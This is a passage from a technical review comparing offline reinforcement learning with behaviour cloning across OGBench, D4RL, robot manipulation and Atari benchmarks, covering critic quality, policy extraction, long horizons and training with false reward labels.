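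The standard OGBench tasks have goals but no reward labels. A variant for ordinary reinforcement learning fixes one goal and computes a reward for every recorded transition. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses 50 of these reward-based tasks and points out that nobody collected the data for a particular task, so a behaviour-cloned policy is only a starting point for solving one.

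### OGBench scores

Park and colleagues compared goal-conditioned cloning with five other methods. GCIVL and GCIQL are goal-conditioned variants of IQL and use multi-step backups. CRL, the contrastive method from the box-moving study, is a one-step method here. HIQL learns the same kind of value function as GCIVL but extracts two policies from it, one to choose intermediate goals and one to reach them. QRL uses a quasimetric network. The table gives percentage success rates for some of the tasks, averaged over eight training runs.

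| Task | Data | Cloning | GCIVL | GCIQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, medium maze | stitch | 45 | 44 | 29 | 53 | 94 |
| Ant, large maze | navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze | stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | navigate | 8 | 24 | 27 | 60 | 89 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | stitch | 29 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 88 |
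| Ant football, open arena | navigate | 5 | 47 | 50 | 23 | 58 |
| Ant football, open arena | stitch | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Robot arm, one cube | play | 6 | 53 | 68 | 19 | 15 |
| Robot arm, 3 × 3 button puzzle | play | 2 | 6 | 95 | 3 | 12 |

Cloning did better on the stitch datasets than their design suggests. On the 13 without camera images, it scored higher than GCIQL on eight and lower on two, and both scored 0 on three, though some margins are within the noise. In three of the four maze and football tasks above, cloning did better with the short trajectories than with the long ones. One likely reason is that a short trajectory goes fairly directly to its end point, so the copied action usually points towards the goal, while a long trajectory may reach a later state by a detour. With short trajectories, the cloning network only has to treat a distant goal like a near one in the same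 direction. This seems to be enough in a medium maze or an open arena, but not in the large maze.

Park and colleagues compare HIQL with CRL and conclude that multi-step methods are better at stitching than one-step methods. CRL's fall from 83% to 11% in the large ant maze suggests that it relied on long trajectories, but HIQL also has a two-level policy, which CRL lacks. GCIVL has the same kind of value function as HIQL but a single policy, and it scored only 18% on the stitch data, against 67% for HIQL. Most of HIQL's lead in this maze therefore comes from how it turns values into actions.

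The results on the robot-arm tasks are harder to explain as imitation. In the button puzzle, pressing a button flips its colour and those of its neighbours, and the recorded arm pressed buttons in arbitrary sequences. Cloning this data solved almost none of the tests, and the one-step method did hardly better, but GCIQL solved 95%. Multi-step backups alone don't explain this, because GCIVL also uses them and solved only 6%.

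Newer methods can handle some of the tasks that no method could in 2024. In the largest ant maze with stitch data, cloning scored 0% and HIQL 2%. GAS later largely solved this task using graph search. Another ant maze contains teleporters that send the robot to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. With navigate data from this maze, cloning scored 26% in 2024 and the best method scored 53%. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 84% for its method, BGP.

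### CQL against cloning on expert and noisy data

In 2022, Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested their proofs by comparing CQL with behaviour cloning on robot, maze and Atari tasks. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* begins with experiments that trained both methods on expert data. Most of the experts were scripted programs, but people recorded the demonstrations for a simulated robot hand. The success rates below are percentages averaged over three training runs.

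| Task, with expert data | Cloning | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze large, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Drawer task: open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Drawer task: close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Drawer task: pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
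| Robot hand: hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Robot hand: door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Robot hand: pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Untuned CQL scored higher than behaviour cloning on only one of these ten tasks, by 2.6 points. Tuned CQL scored higher on eight, but the difference exceeded the spread between training runs only on the three drawer tasks.

The researchers tuned the method without trial runs in the environment, by watching how the critic's values changed during training. Where the values kept falling, as with the robot hand, they took this as a sign of overfitting and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Where the values levelled off, they added a regulariser meant to increase the network's effective capacity. For AntMaze and the robot hand, they used the smallest penalty that kept the values from diverging.

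The researchers gave behaviour cloning an advantage that CQL did not have by reporting the best cloned policy from any point in training and, in AntMaze, choosing its network size by testing it in the maze. CQL's better results on the drawer tasks are therefore unlikely to come from poor tuning of the cloned policy.

The second experiment compared CQL trained on noisy data with cloning trained on the same amount of expert data. For the drawer tasks, both datasets contained 5,000 trajectories. The researchers had discarded all failures from the expert set. The noisy version of the script succeeded in 40–50% of its attempts to open or close drawers and in about 70% of its grasps. CQL with the noisy data reached 85.7% on pick-place-open-grasp, compared with 14.5% for cloning. On the other two tasks, CQL reached 90.3% and 92.4%, compared with 17.4% and 33.2% for cloning.

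Most of this gap comes from the data. On pick-place-open-grasp, switching from cloning to tuned CQL with expert data added 9 points, and switching CQL from expert to noisy data added another 62. The second gain may have come from the failures, which could teach the critic which actions to avoid, or from the wider range of situations in the noisy data, which might also help a clone. The published scores for these tasks do not include cloning on the noisy data, either plain or filtered, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

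A small grid world gave a cleaner comparison. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the test began from the same starting states. The conservative methods did much better than cloning when the starting states changed, even though the data still contained only optimal actions. They also overtook cloning as the researchers mixed in more random data, and here cloning trained on the same mixture.

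### Studies in which cloning won

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found the opposite with human demonstrators in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Operators controlled a simulated robot arm remotely, and the methods that used rewards received only a binary reward for completing the task. One dataset held 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and another held 300 from six operators of mixed ability. For comparison, the researchers also collected data from a reinforcement learning program at various stages of training. BCQ, an early conservative method, restricts the policy to actions close to those generated by a model of the data. BC-RNN is behaviour cloning with a network that remembers recent observations.

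| Task and data | Cloning | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine data | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Move a can, machine data | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Fit a square nut, one skilled operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Fit a square nut, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Move a can, paired successes and failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

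BCQ did better than cloning on machine data and worse on most of the human data. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a person's next movement depends on what they have just done as well as on what is in front of them. Backups rely on the current state being enough to predict what follows. Adding memory to cloning produced large gains, particularly with six operators, which supports this explanation. CQL's failures must have another cause as well, because it scored 1.3% on machine data for the can task.

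The paired dataset is the study's most direct test of labels. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which the arm threw the can out of the bin. A method that used the labels should have learned to copy only the successes. However, plain cloning, which ignores the labels, beat both BCQ and CQL. IRIS, which combines a learned value function with a policy that has memory, achieved the best result, 75.3%.

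Filtering the paired dataset and cloning only its 100 successes would have been an easy way to use these labels. It would probably have matched or beaten every method in the comparison, because BC-RNN reached at least 75% on the can task with a fifth of the normal human data, or 40 to 60 demonstrations. The labels contained enough information to improve the policy, but the two conservative methods did not extract it.

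Skilled and clumsy operators also get the same binary label if both finish the task. On the can task, adding 100 demonstrations from the least experienced operators to 100 from the best ones lowered BCQ's success rate from 62.0% to 48.0%. Plain cloning's rate fell from 83.3% to 76.0%, while BC-RNN's stayed at or near 100%.

Cloning has also done well in unfamiliar environments. *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained methods on recordings from a limited number of levels in Procgen, a set of two-dimensional video games, and tested them on new levels. It ran a similar test with new shopping instructions in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Cloning typically beat both offline reinforcement learning and sequence models. All the offline methods did much worse than online reinforcement learning, even on their training levels. A new level consists largely of unseen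 states, so backups through the dataset give reinforcement learning no direct advantage there.

The result does not hold everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained teams of agents on several tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. A form of offline reinforcement learning performed best in each of four environments, but CQL was weaker in the two whose data came mostly from experts.

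### How tuning budgets change the ranking

Offline learning is supposed to avoid trial and error, yet researchers often choose their settings by running many trained policies in the environment and reporting the best. This gives a method with more settings to try more chances to do well. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) recalculated published results for different numbers of trials. In one comparison, the ranking of two offline methods, CRR and BREMEN, reversed once a user could test eight or more policies. Cloning was the better choice when only a few policies could be tested.

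Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, turned this idea into a standard procedure. They fix one range for each setting across all datasets. For each method, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges and record each policy's return over many episodes. They then simulate tuning by drawing eight of the policies, which a selection algorithm tests one episode at a time, favouring those with high or still uncertain returns. The score after a given number of test episodes is the true average return of the policy that looks best at that point. They repeat the simulation 500 times.

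No method did well on all nine D4RL datasets. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, ranked first for at least one budget on five of them, and IQL did so on four. Three model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and train on those predictions, did not beat behaviour cloning at any budget on the datasets outside simulated locomotion. Most methods in the comparison had originally been tested only on locomotion and the robot hand.

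More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On one dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. One lucky episode could make such a policy look like the best of the eight, so the average score dipped before further tests corrected the mistake.

Jackson and colleagues also replaced the plain cloning term in ReBRAC with advantage-weighted cloning. At every budget, the new method beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and did worse on only one. This suggests that keeping the policy close to the data does less harm when the critic helps choose which recorded actions to imitate. They left CQL out of their combined framework because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity. CQL is the conservative method in many of the older comparisons with cloning, so its losses there are weaker evidence against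 conservative learning in general.

Some methods need much less testing than others. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses the same procedure and finds that BGP reaches 80% success in the teleporter maze after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200. Even a configuration picked without tuning beat the tuned baselines.

The choice of test can also change how methods rank. Park and colleagues found that GCIQL scored 64% and QRL 37% on one D4RL dataset for the large ant maze, which has a single test goal. On OGBench's own data for the same maze layout, with five test goals, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL 75%.

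Tuning in the environment also affects what a score can show about labels, because each test episode gives the researcher new information about reward, which they use when choosing the best of many policies. Kumar, Hong and colleagues trained their clone without rewards, but they used rewards to pick the best checkpoint to report.

### Which data favour which method

Variation in outcomes is the most consistent predictor of whether value-based methods outperform cloning. Cloning is hard to beat when nearly all episodes are good, and value-based methods gain most when the data mix good and bad behaviour. This pattern appears in the drawer tasks, in Mandlekar and colleagues' machine data and in the multi-agent study. It also agrees with the proofs, in which labels cannot improve on perfect demonstrations. Variation alone is not enough, though, as the BCQ and CQL results on the paired dataset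 show.

The range of recorded actions matters too. OGBench varied the noise added to a scripted expert's movements. Without noise, success at moving a single cube fell from 99% to 6%. The near-perfect car data in Kim and colleagues' study also lacked this variety.

Reinforcement learning has the advantage when starting states change at test time, at least in the grid world and the medium AntMaze. The clone has still learned good actions for the recorded states, but rare states near the new starting point may need more weight than the data give them. When actions depend on earlier ones, cloning with memory has the advantage, unless the critic also has access to the history. Cloning has often done better in entirely new environments, although the multi-agent results suggest that a mixed dataset can reverse this.

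Task length is a less reliable guide to which method does better. Kumar, Hong and colleagues noted that CQL's advantage with noisy data grew as the horizon lengthened from 40 steps in the easiest drawer task to 80 in the hardest. But in the large AntMaze, when both methods were trained on expert routes from the starting point used in the test, cloning sometimes reached the goal and tuned CQL never did.

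### Higher scores without credit propagation

Neither D4RL nor OGBench tests a sparse human label directly. Both use programs to compute a reward for every transition, even if that reward is usually zero. In the reward-based OGBench tasks, according to *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025), the reward at each step is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, of which a robot-arm task can have up to 16. The critic therefore gets new information whenever the robot completes a subtask, and can learn the next few useful actions without carrying credit back from the end of the task. A person who judged only the finished result would give the critic much less information.

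A method can also beat cloning by choosing better actions near the reward and copying the data everywhere else, as the KL-penalised policy did at $\lambda = 1$ in the worked example. In other cases the reward may hardly matter, since conservative methods sometimes score well even when the labels are false. A low score is just as ambiguous. CQL could have scored 0% in the large AntMaze because credit never reached the start, or because the policy failed to follow a sound critic.

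The Atari experiments by Kumar, Hong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of credit propagation, because they gave CQL and a one-step method the same data and rewards. Half of each dataset came from a trained player and half from early, mostly random play. CQL scored higher on five of the seven games, often by a wide margin, including 157.5 against 29.8 on Asterix and 125.0 against 22.5 on Seaquest. The one-step method scored higher on Pong and Q\*bert. It also had the advantage of being tuned in the games themselves, while CQL was tuned offline.

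Multi-step backups are a natural explanation for such large gaps, but the two methods also choose actions differently. The one-step method used advantage-weighted cloning, with a single temperature for all seven games. The researchers found that results with a given temperature varied widely, and suggested that it may need to be set separately for each state. CQL needs no temperature, because on Atari it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Part of its lead may therefore come from how it turns value estimates into actions, not from the estimates themselves.

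## Experiments that separate the value function from the policy

A label's influence can disappear in the critic, during policy extraction, or when the finished policy enters unseen states. As the Atari comparison showed, we cannot tell from a final score where the influence was lost.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park and colleagues looked for what limits performance by varying the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately. If more critic data raises the score and more policy data does not, the critic is the limit. They used critics that train without any input from the policy, so they could extract many policies from the same critic. In one ant maze, the amounts of data ranged from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. The study covered eight environments and took 15,488 training runs.

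### Comparing extraction methods

In each environment, Park and colleagues trained IQL and a one-step critic, then extracted policies with advantage-weighted cloning, with DDPG+BC and by sampling. The sampling method draws up to 64 actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The scores below are averages over all amounts of data.

| Task | Critic | Weighted cloning | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
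|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | one-step | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant, large maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant, large maze, one goal | one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, large maze, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant, large maze, any goal | one-step | 37 | 58 | 51 |
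| Robot arm with camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC equalled or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic, if scores within 5% of the best count as equal. The exception was the robot arm task with an IQL critic.

On the walker task (exorl-walker), changing the policy extraction method while keeping the same IQL critic nearly doubled the score, from 99 to 191. Replacing IQL with a one-step critic made almost no difference. The walker earns a reward at every step, so a critic can learn which actions are good without assigning credit over many steps. On the similar cheetah task, the one-step critic was better than IQL with every extraction method.

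The ant maze with one fixed goal is much closer to the case of a sparse human label, because its only reward comes at the end of a long route. The one-step critic scored 0 there under every extraction method, while IQL scored between 12 and 24. No extraction method can recover a signal that the critic never learned. But CRL, which is also a one-step method, scored up to 58 in the version of the maze where the ant must reach any given goal. CRL can treat every state that the ant later reached as a goal, so it learns from far more successes than a single fixed reward provides.

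### Why weighted cloning makes poor use of the critic

Advantage-weighted cloning can only learn actions within the range of the recorded ones. DDPG+BC can go somewhat beyond them because it follows the critic's gradient, the direction of change in the action that raises its estimated value. On the walker task, the actions from advantage-weighted cloning stayed near the middle of the possible range, while those from DDPG+BC were more spread out.

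The weights also reduce the amount of data the policy effectively learns from. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. Lowering the temperature makes the policy follow the critic more closely but also lets a few transitions dominate training. Park and colleagues saw severe overfitting at a low temperature with 100,000 transitions in the ant maze.

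Because the weights are positive, weighted cloning can also turn back into plain cloning when a flexible network memorises the data. The policy then copies an action with weight 0.01 as closely as one with weight 100, and the labels affect it only where the network cannot fit the actions in similar states separately. DDPG+BC is less prone to this because the value term can move the policy away from a bad recorded action even when the data contain no alternative.

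### Penalty strength decides whether a better critic helps

In the ant maze with varying goals, policies from weighted cloning improved with more policy data but hardly at all with more critic data, at every temperature Park and colleagues tried. DDPG+BC showed the same pattern when its cloning term was strong, but when the term was weak, the amount of critic data became the main limit. An intermediate cloning coefficient of 1 gave good results across the whole range of data sizes, even with only 100,000 transitions.

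With a strong penalty, additional labels can therefore improve the critic without improving the policy. The size of this effect for human labels is unknown. Programs computed all the rewards in the study, so every transition added to the critic's training data came with a reward, whereas a person might label only a few of those transitions.

The study also leaves out CQL and TD3+BC, whose critics depend on the policy during training, so a strong penalty may also damage the critic. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* when they varied CQL's penalty on a two-cube task. CQL took the fewest actions outside the normal recorded range at a coefficient of 2, but its success rate peaked at 10. Above 10, success fell and the policy stayed no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers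 all values together and flattens the differences between actions. If so, it erases the critic's ranking of the actions, and a better extraction method could not restore it.

### Errors in the states that the policy visits

To study unseen states, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of an expert policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big].$$

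They calculated this error for three sets of states $p$. Training error uses the states in the training data, and validation error uses states from recorded trajectories held out of training. Evaluation error uses the states the policy visits when it acts, and is the only one of the three that includes states unlike anything in the data.

The researchers trained IQL offline on two ant mazes, a kitchen task and three robot-hand tasks, then continued training it online. In many of these tasks, the evaluation error fell while the training and validation errors stayed flat. Evaluation error was also the best predictor of the policy's return.

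Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already be very good at choosing actions in states like the recorded ones. The experiment only partly supports this, since an error can stay flat without being low. The policy came from weighted cloning, which the same study found uses the critic poorly. Online learning also gave IQL new rewards, so the improvement in visited states may come partly from a better critic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance from the expert is an imperfect measure, because two very different actions can be equally good. The results do show that a policy can improve a great deal without any visible change in its error on the recorded states.

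Another of their experiments isolates the policy's generalisation more cleanly. They trained two goal-conditioned clones in the ant maze, one on the ant's ordinary coordinates and the other on the same coordinates passed through a set of smooth, reversible functions, which preserved all the information. The two clones had nearly identical training and validation errors, but the second had a lower evaluation error and reached the goal much more often. Neither clone was trained on rewards, so behaviour in unfamiliar states can improve without labels.

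Recent work on plain cloning confirms that errors on recorded states can be misleading. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones on simulated robot tasks, using scripted demonstrations that imitate the properties of human ones. Success generally stayed level or kept rising while the validation loss got worse. One of their hypotheses is that an overfitted clone follows recorded movements more closely and so stays out of unfamiliar states, but they have not yet tested this directly.

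Recording more varied states can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions, and IQL generally did better with the noisier data even though the recorded actions were worse.

### Consulting the critic while the policy acts

If a policy chooses badly in an unfamiliar state, the critic may still know a better action. Park and colleagues tested this with on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), which adjusts each action just before the robot takes it:

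$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A second method, test-time training (TTT), continues to train the policy on the states it visits, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The critic stays fixed in both methods and receives no new rewards, so any improvement comes from what the critic had already learned from the recorded rewards.

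OPEX and TTT improved on IQL in many of the eight tasks, often by a large margin. This is the study's most direct evidence that a critic can extend a label's influence to states where the policy does not follow it. But some of the gain may have come from recorded states, because the original policies again used weighted cloning. The researchers did not measure the gains in recorded and unseen states separately. The best value of $\eta$ ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across tasks, so it would be hard to choose without trial runs.

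Later methods go further and train the policy purely by imitation, using the critic only at test time. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. At each step, their method, QGF, predicts the finished action, calculates the critic's gradient there, and uses that gradient to steer the rest of the process. Over 20 manipulation tasks, QGF beat a method that adjusts only the finished action, as OPEX does, and matched the best method that used the critic to train its policy. All the methods shared the same IQL critic, so the differences came from policy extraction.

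Lin and colleagues used the simpler sampling method, in which a cloned flow policy proposes several actions and the critic picks one. Over 30 tasks, this raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.89% to 68.49%. Their results on the two-cube task show the critic's contribution clearly:

| How the policy chooses an action | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| One action from the clone | 7.2 |
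| A random choice among 32 actions from the clone | 6.7 |
| The critic's choice among 2 | 69.3 |
| The critic's choice among 4 | 77.1 |
| The critic's choice among 32 | 62.4 |

The clone was trained without rewards and never changed, so the rise in success from about 7% to 69% must come from the critic's ranking. The critic was trained on rewards for reaching goals, not on human judgements. Success fell again with 32 proposals, probably because a larger set was more likely to include an unusual action that the critic overrated.

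In Park and colleagues' 2024 comparison, sampling usually did worse than DDPG+BC. Their cloned policies used Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak and so poorly represent a choice between two distinct actions. Flow policies can represent both actions, which may explain why sampling did so well in the later study.

The number of proposals acts like a penalty strength that the user can change after training. In state A of the worked example, *move* makes up 20% of the recorded actions. If the critic correctly prefers *move* to *stop*, the policy moves whenever at least one of its $N$ proposals is *move*, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^N$. This is 0.36 for two proposals, 0.59 for four and 0.97 for 16. If *move* made up only 1% of the data, 16 proposals would include it 15% of the time. Lin and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method to be that the critic cannot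 choose an action that the clone does not propose.

### Critics on long tasks

These results suggest that policies often fail to use what a critic has learned, but the critic can also fail on long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* after reducing the other two problems. They used more expressive policies and datasets of up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. They also removed some test goals that might have required the policy to act in states unlike those in the data.

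Four standard methods (cloning, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, a relative of TD3+BC) failed to solve all four chosen tasks. None had any success on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Larger networks of up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

The researchers used a toy task called a combination lock to trace part of the problem to the critic. The agent has to choose correctly between two actions in each of $H$ states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary backups, which cover one transition, with backups that cover 64 transitions before relying on the critic's estimate. Both critics had similar errors on their training targets, but the one trained with ordinary backups was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

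A critic that makes only small errors at each step can still badly misestimate the value at the start. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an undiscounted, deterministic task, the total error is exactly the sum of the errors at each later step. If those errors are random and largely independent, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. An error of 0.01 per step becomes about 0.6 over 4,000 steps, which is large compared with a single label of 1. The total grows faster if the errors are systematic, because they do not cancel out.

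Longer backups make the critic rely on its own estimates less often. In tests by Park and colleagues in 2025, longer backups considerably improved SAC+BC on many tasks. Two-level policies like HIQL's helped on a different set of tasks. The researchers combined both ideas in SHARSA, in which a clone proposes intermediate goals and a critic picks the best. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

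SHARSA's critic estimates the value of the behaviour policy, so SHARSA is a one-step method in this report's terms. On very long tasks, avoiding accumulated errors can evidently matter more than assuming that later choices will improve. However, SHARSA assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

### The cost of longer backups

As with CPQL, longer backups make the critic's estimates depend on what the recorded actor did next. In the worked example, a backup covering both steps from A values *move* at 0, and the five successes from B have no effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) argues more generally that such backups leave it unclear which policy the critic is valuing. *Transitive RL* (2025) argues that they also shorten the problem by only a constant factor, and instead builds the value of a long route from the values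 of its parts. Its method applies to goal-reaching tasks, so it does not directly cover ratings on a scale.

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove a stronger negative result. Suppose the first action determines whether an episode succeeds, but the outcome appears only at the end. A method that trains on short segments containing neither the first action nor the outcome cannot learn which action is better, however much data it has. This limit does not apply to every method with longer backups, because such methods normally add an estimate of what follows the segment, and that estimate can carry information from the end of the episode.

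Xu and colleagues designed HQL to keep the benefits of longer backups without copying the recorded mistakes. It extends a backup through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of $N$ actions proposed by a cloned policy. Otherwise, the backup stops there and uses the value of the best proposal. In the worked example with four proposals, at least one proposal at M is *right* 59% of the time, so HQL usually rejects the recorded *left*. This gives *move* an average value of about 0.53, well above the 0.3 for *stop*.

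On the combination lock, backups of 64 transitions failed when as few as 0.2% of the later actions in each recorded segment were wrong. HQL had the lowest error at every length. It averaged a 74% success rate over six groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 49% for the best method with fixed-length backups. Of HQL's backups, 77% covered only one transition and none covered more than six, so its advantage came from choosing which backups to extend rather than from moving rewards across many transitions at once.

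Those success rates were measured after online training that lasted as long as the offline training. After offline training alone, HQL averaged 40%, and in the largest ant maze it succeeded in only 1% of attempts, compared with 87% after online training. The offline results are the relevant ones for a fixed set of human labels, and they show that carrying a sparse reward across a long task remains difficult.

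### Why distant labels have less effect on the policy

Even an accurate critic may give a conservative policy little guidance far from a reward. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, derive a limit for the ideal policy in advantage-weighted cloning. Let $\Delta_Q$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of the supported actions in a state, and let $T$ be the temperature. Then

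$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi,\beta)^2\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8T^2} + I(A;G\mid S).$$

The distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the most probability that the policy can have shifted between actions, compared with the data. The term $I(A;G \mid S)$ measures how much the goal $G$ reveals about the recorded action $A$ in a given state. It is zero in a task with no goal input, so only the critic's values can move the policy away from the data.

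Suppose the worst recorded action in a state wastes two steps on the way to a label of 1, with a discount of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.1. If the label is 30 steps away, the critic's values can shift at most about 5 percentage points of probability. If it is 300 steps away, they can shift less than half a point, so the policy is almost a clone even with a perfect critic. A lower temperature would give the distant label more influence, but it would also weaken the restraint near the label, so the same critic errors there would affect the policy more.

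Zhou and colleagues also found that training on long tasks can harm the policy directly. They trained policies on goals at different distances, then tested each policy with a perfect planner that gave it only nearby goals. Goal-conditioned clones trained on distant goals were much worse at reaching these nearby ones. A distant goal reveals little about the next action, so the clones had learned to rely less on goals in general. Policies that also used a critic declined less, which suggests that value estimates can supply some of the guidance that distant goals do not.

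## Experiments with false, missing or few labels

If labels hardly affect a conservative policy, false labels should produce much the same policy as true ones. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents, some on the true rewards and others on one of three false versions: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Programs computed the true rewards, so none were human labels.

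The study used five algorithms: CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two train the critic to be as pessimistic about the policy as the data allow. The table gives some of the D4RL scores for three simulated robots, on a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy and "replay" data from a mixture of policies. An episode ends early if the hopper or the walker falls over, but every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps.

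| Data | Cloning | Method | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
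| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Halfcheetah, random | 1.9 | ATAC | 2.2 | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Halfcheetah, random | 1.9 | CQL | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC scored 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with reversed ones, compared with 53.3 for cloning. The true rewards gave no higher score, so the lead of about 40 points over cloning does not show that ATAC learned a lot from its rewards.

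### How a policy can improve without true labels

A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recorded episodes tend to be the best. Li and colleagues call this pattern length bias. A pessimistic learner can exploit it without any information about the task. Suppose every reward is 0, the discount is 0.9, and the critic assigns a value of −10 to any state missing from the data. A recorded step that leads out of the data is then worth −9. If that step is the only one available from its state, the step leading to that state is worth −8.1. A step onto a path that never leaves the data is worth 0, so the policy takes that path and stays upright.

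A cloned policy copies recorded actions one step at a time, including those that lead to a fall a few steps later. On the medium hopper data, recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average and the cloned policy's lasted 541. Trained with zero rewards, ATAC's policy lasted almost the full 1,000 steps. Its backups carried information about the edge of the data to earlier states, as they would a label. A policy can therefore beat cloning through credit propagation even when the labels contribute nothing.

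The study's main theorem treats pessimism as a constraint. Let $\tilde r$ be the false reward and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the data that consists of action $a$ in state $s$. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\big(\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\big)\Big] = 0.$$

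The constraint allows only policies that never leave the data, and the false reward only determines how those policies are ranked. Li and colleagues call a dataset $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased if, for each false reward considered, every policy that nearly solves this constrained problem falls short of the best true return by at most about $\varepsilon$. The learned policy then falls short by at most about $\varepsilon$, plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Data from an optimal policy are infinitely positively biased, because a policy can stay within them only by acting optimally.

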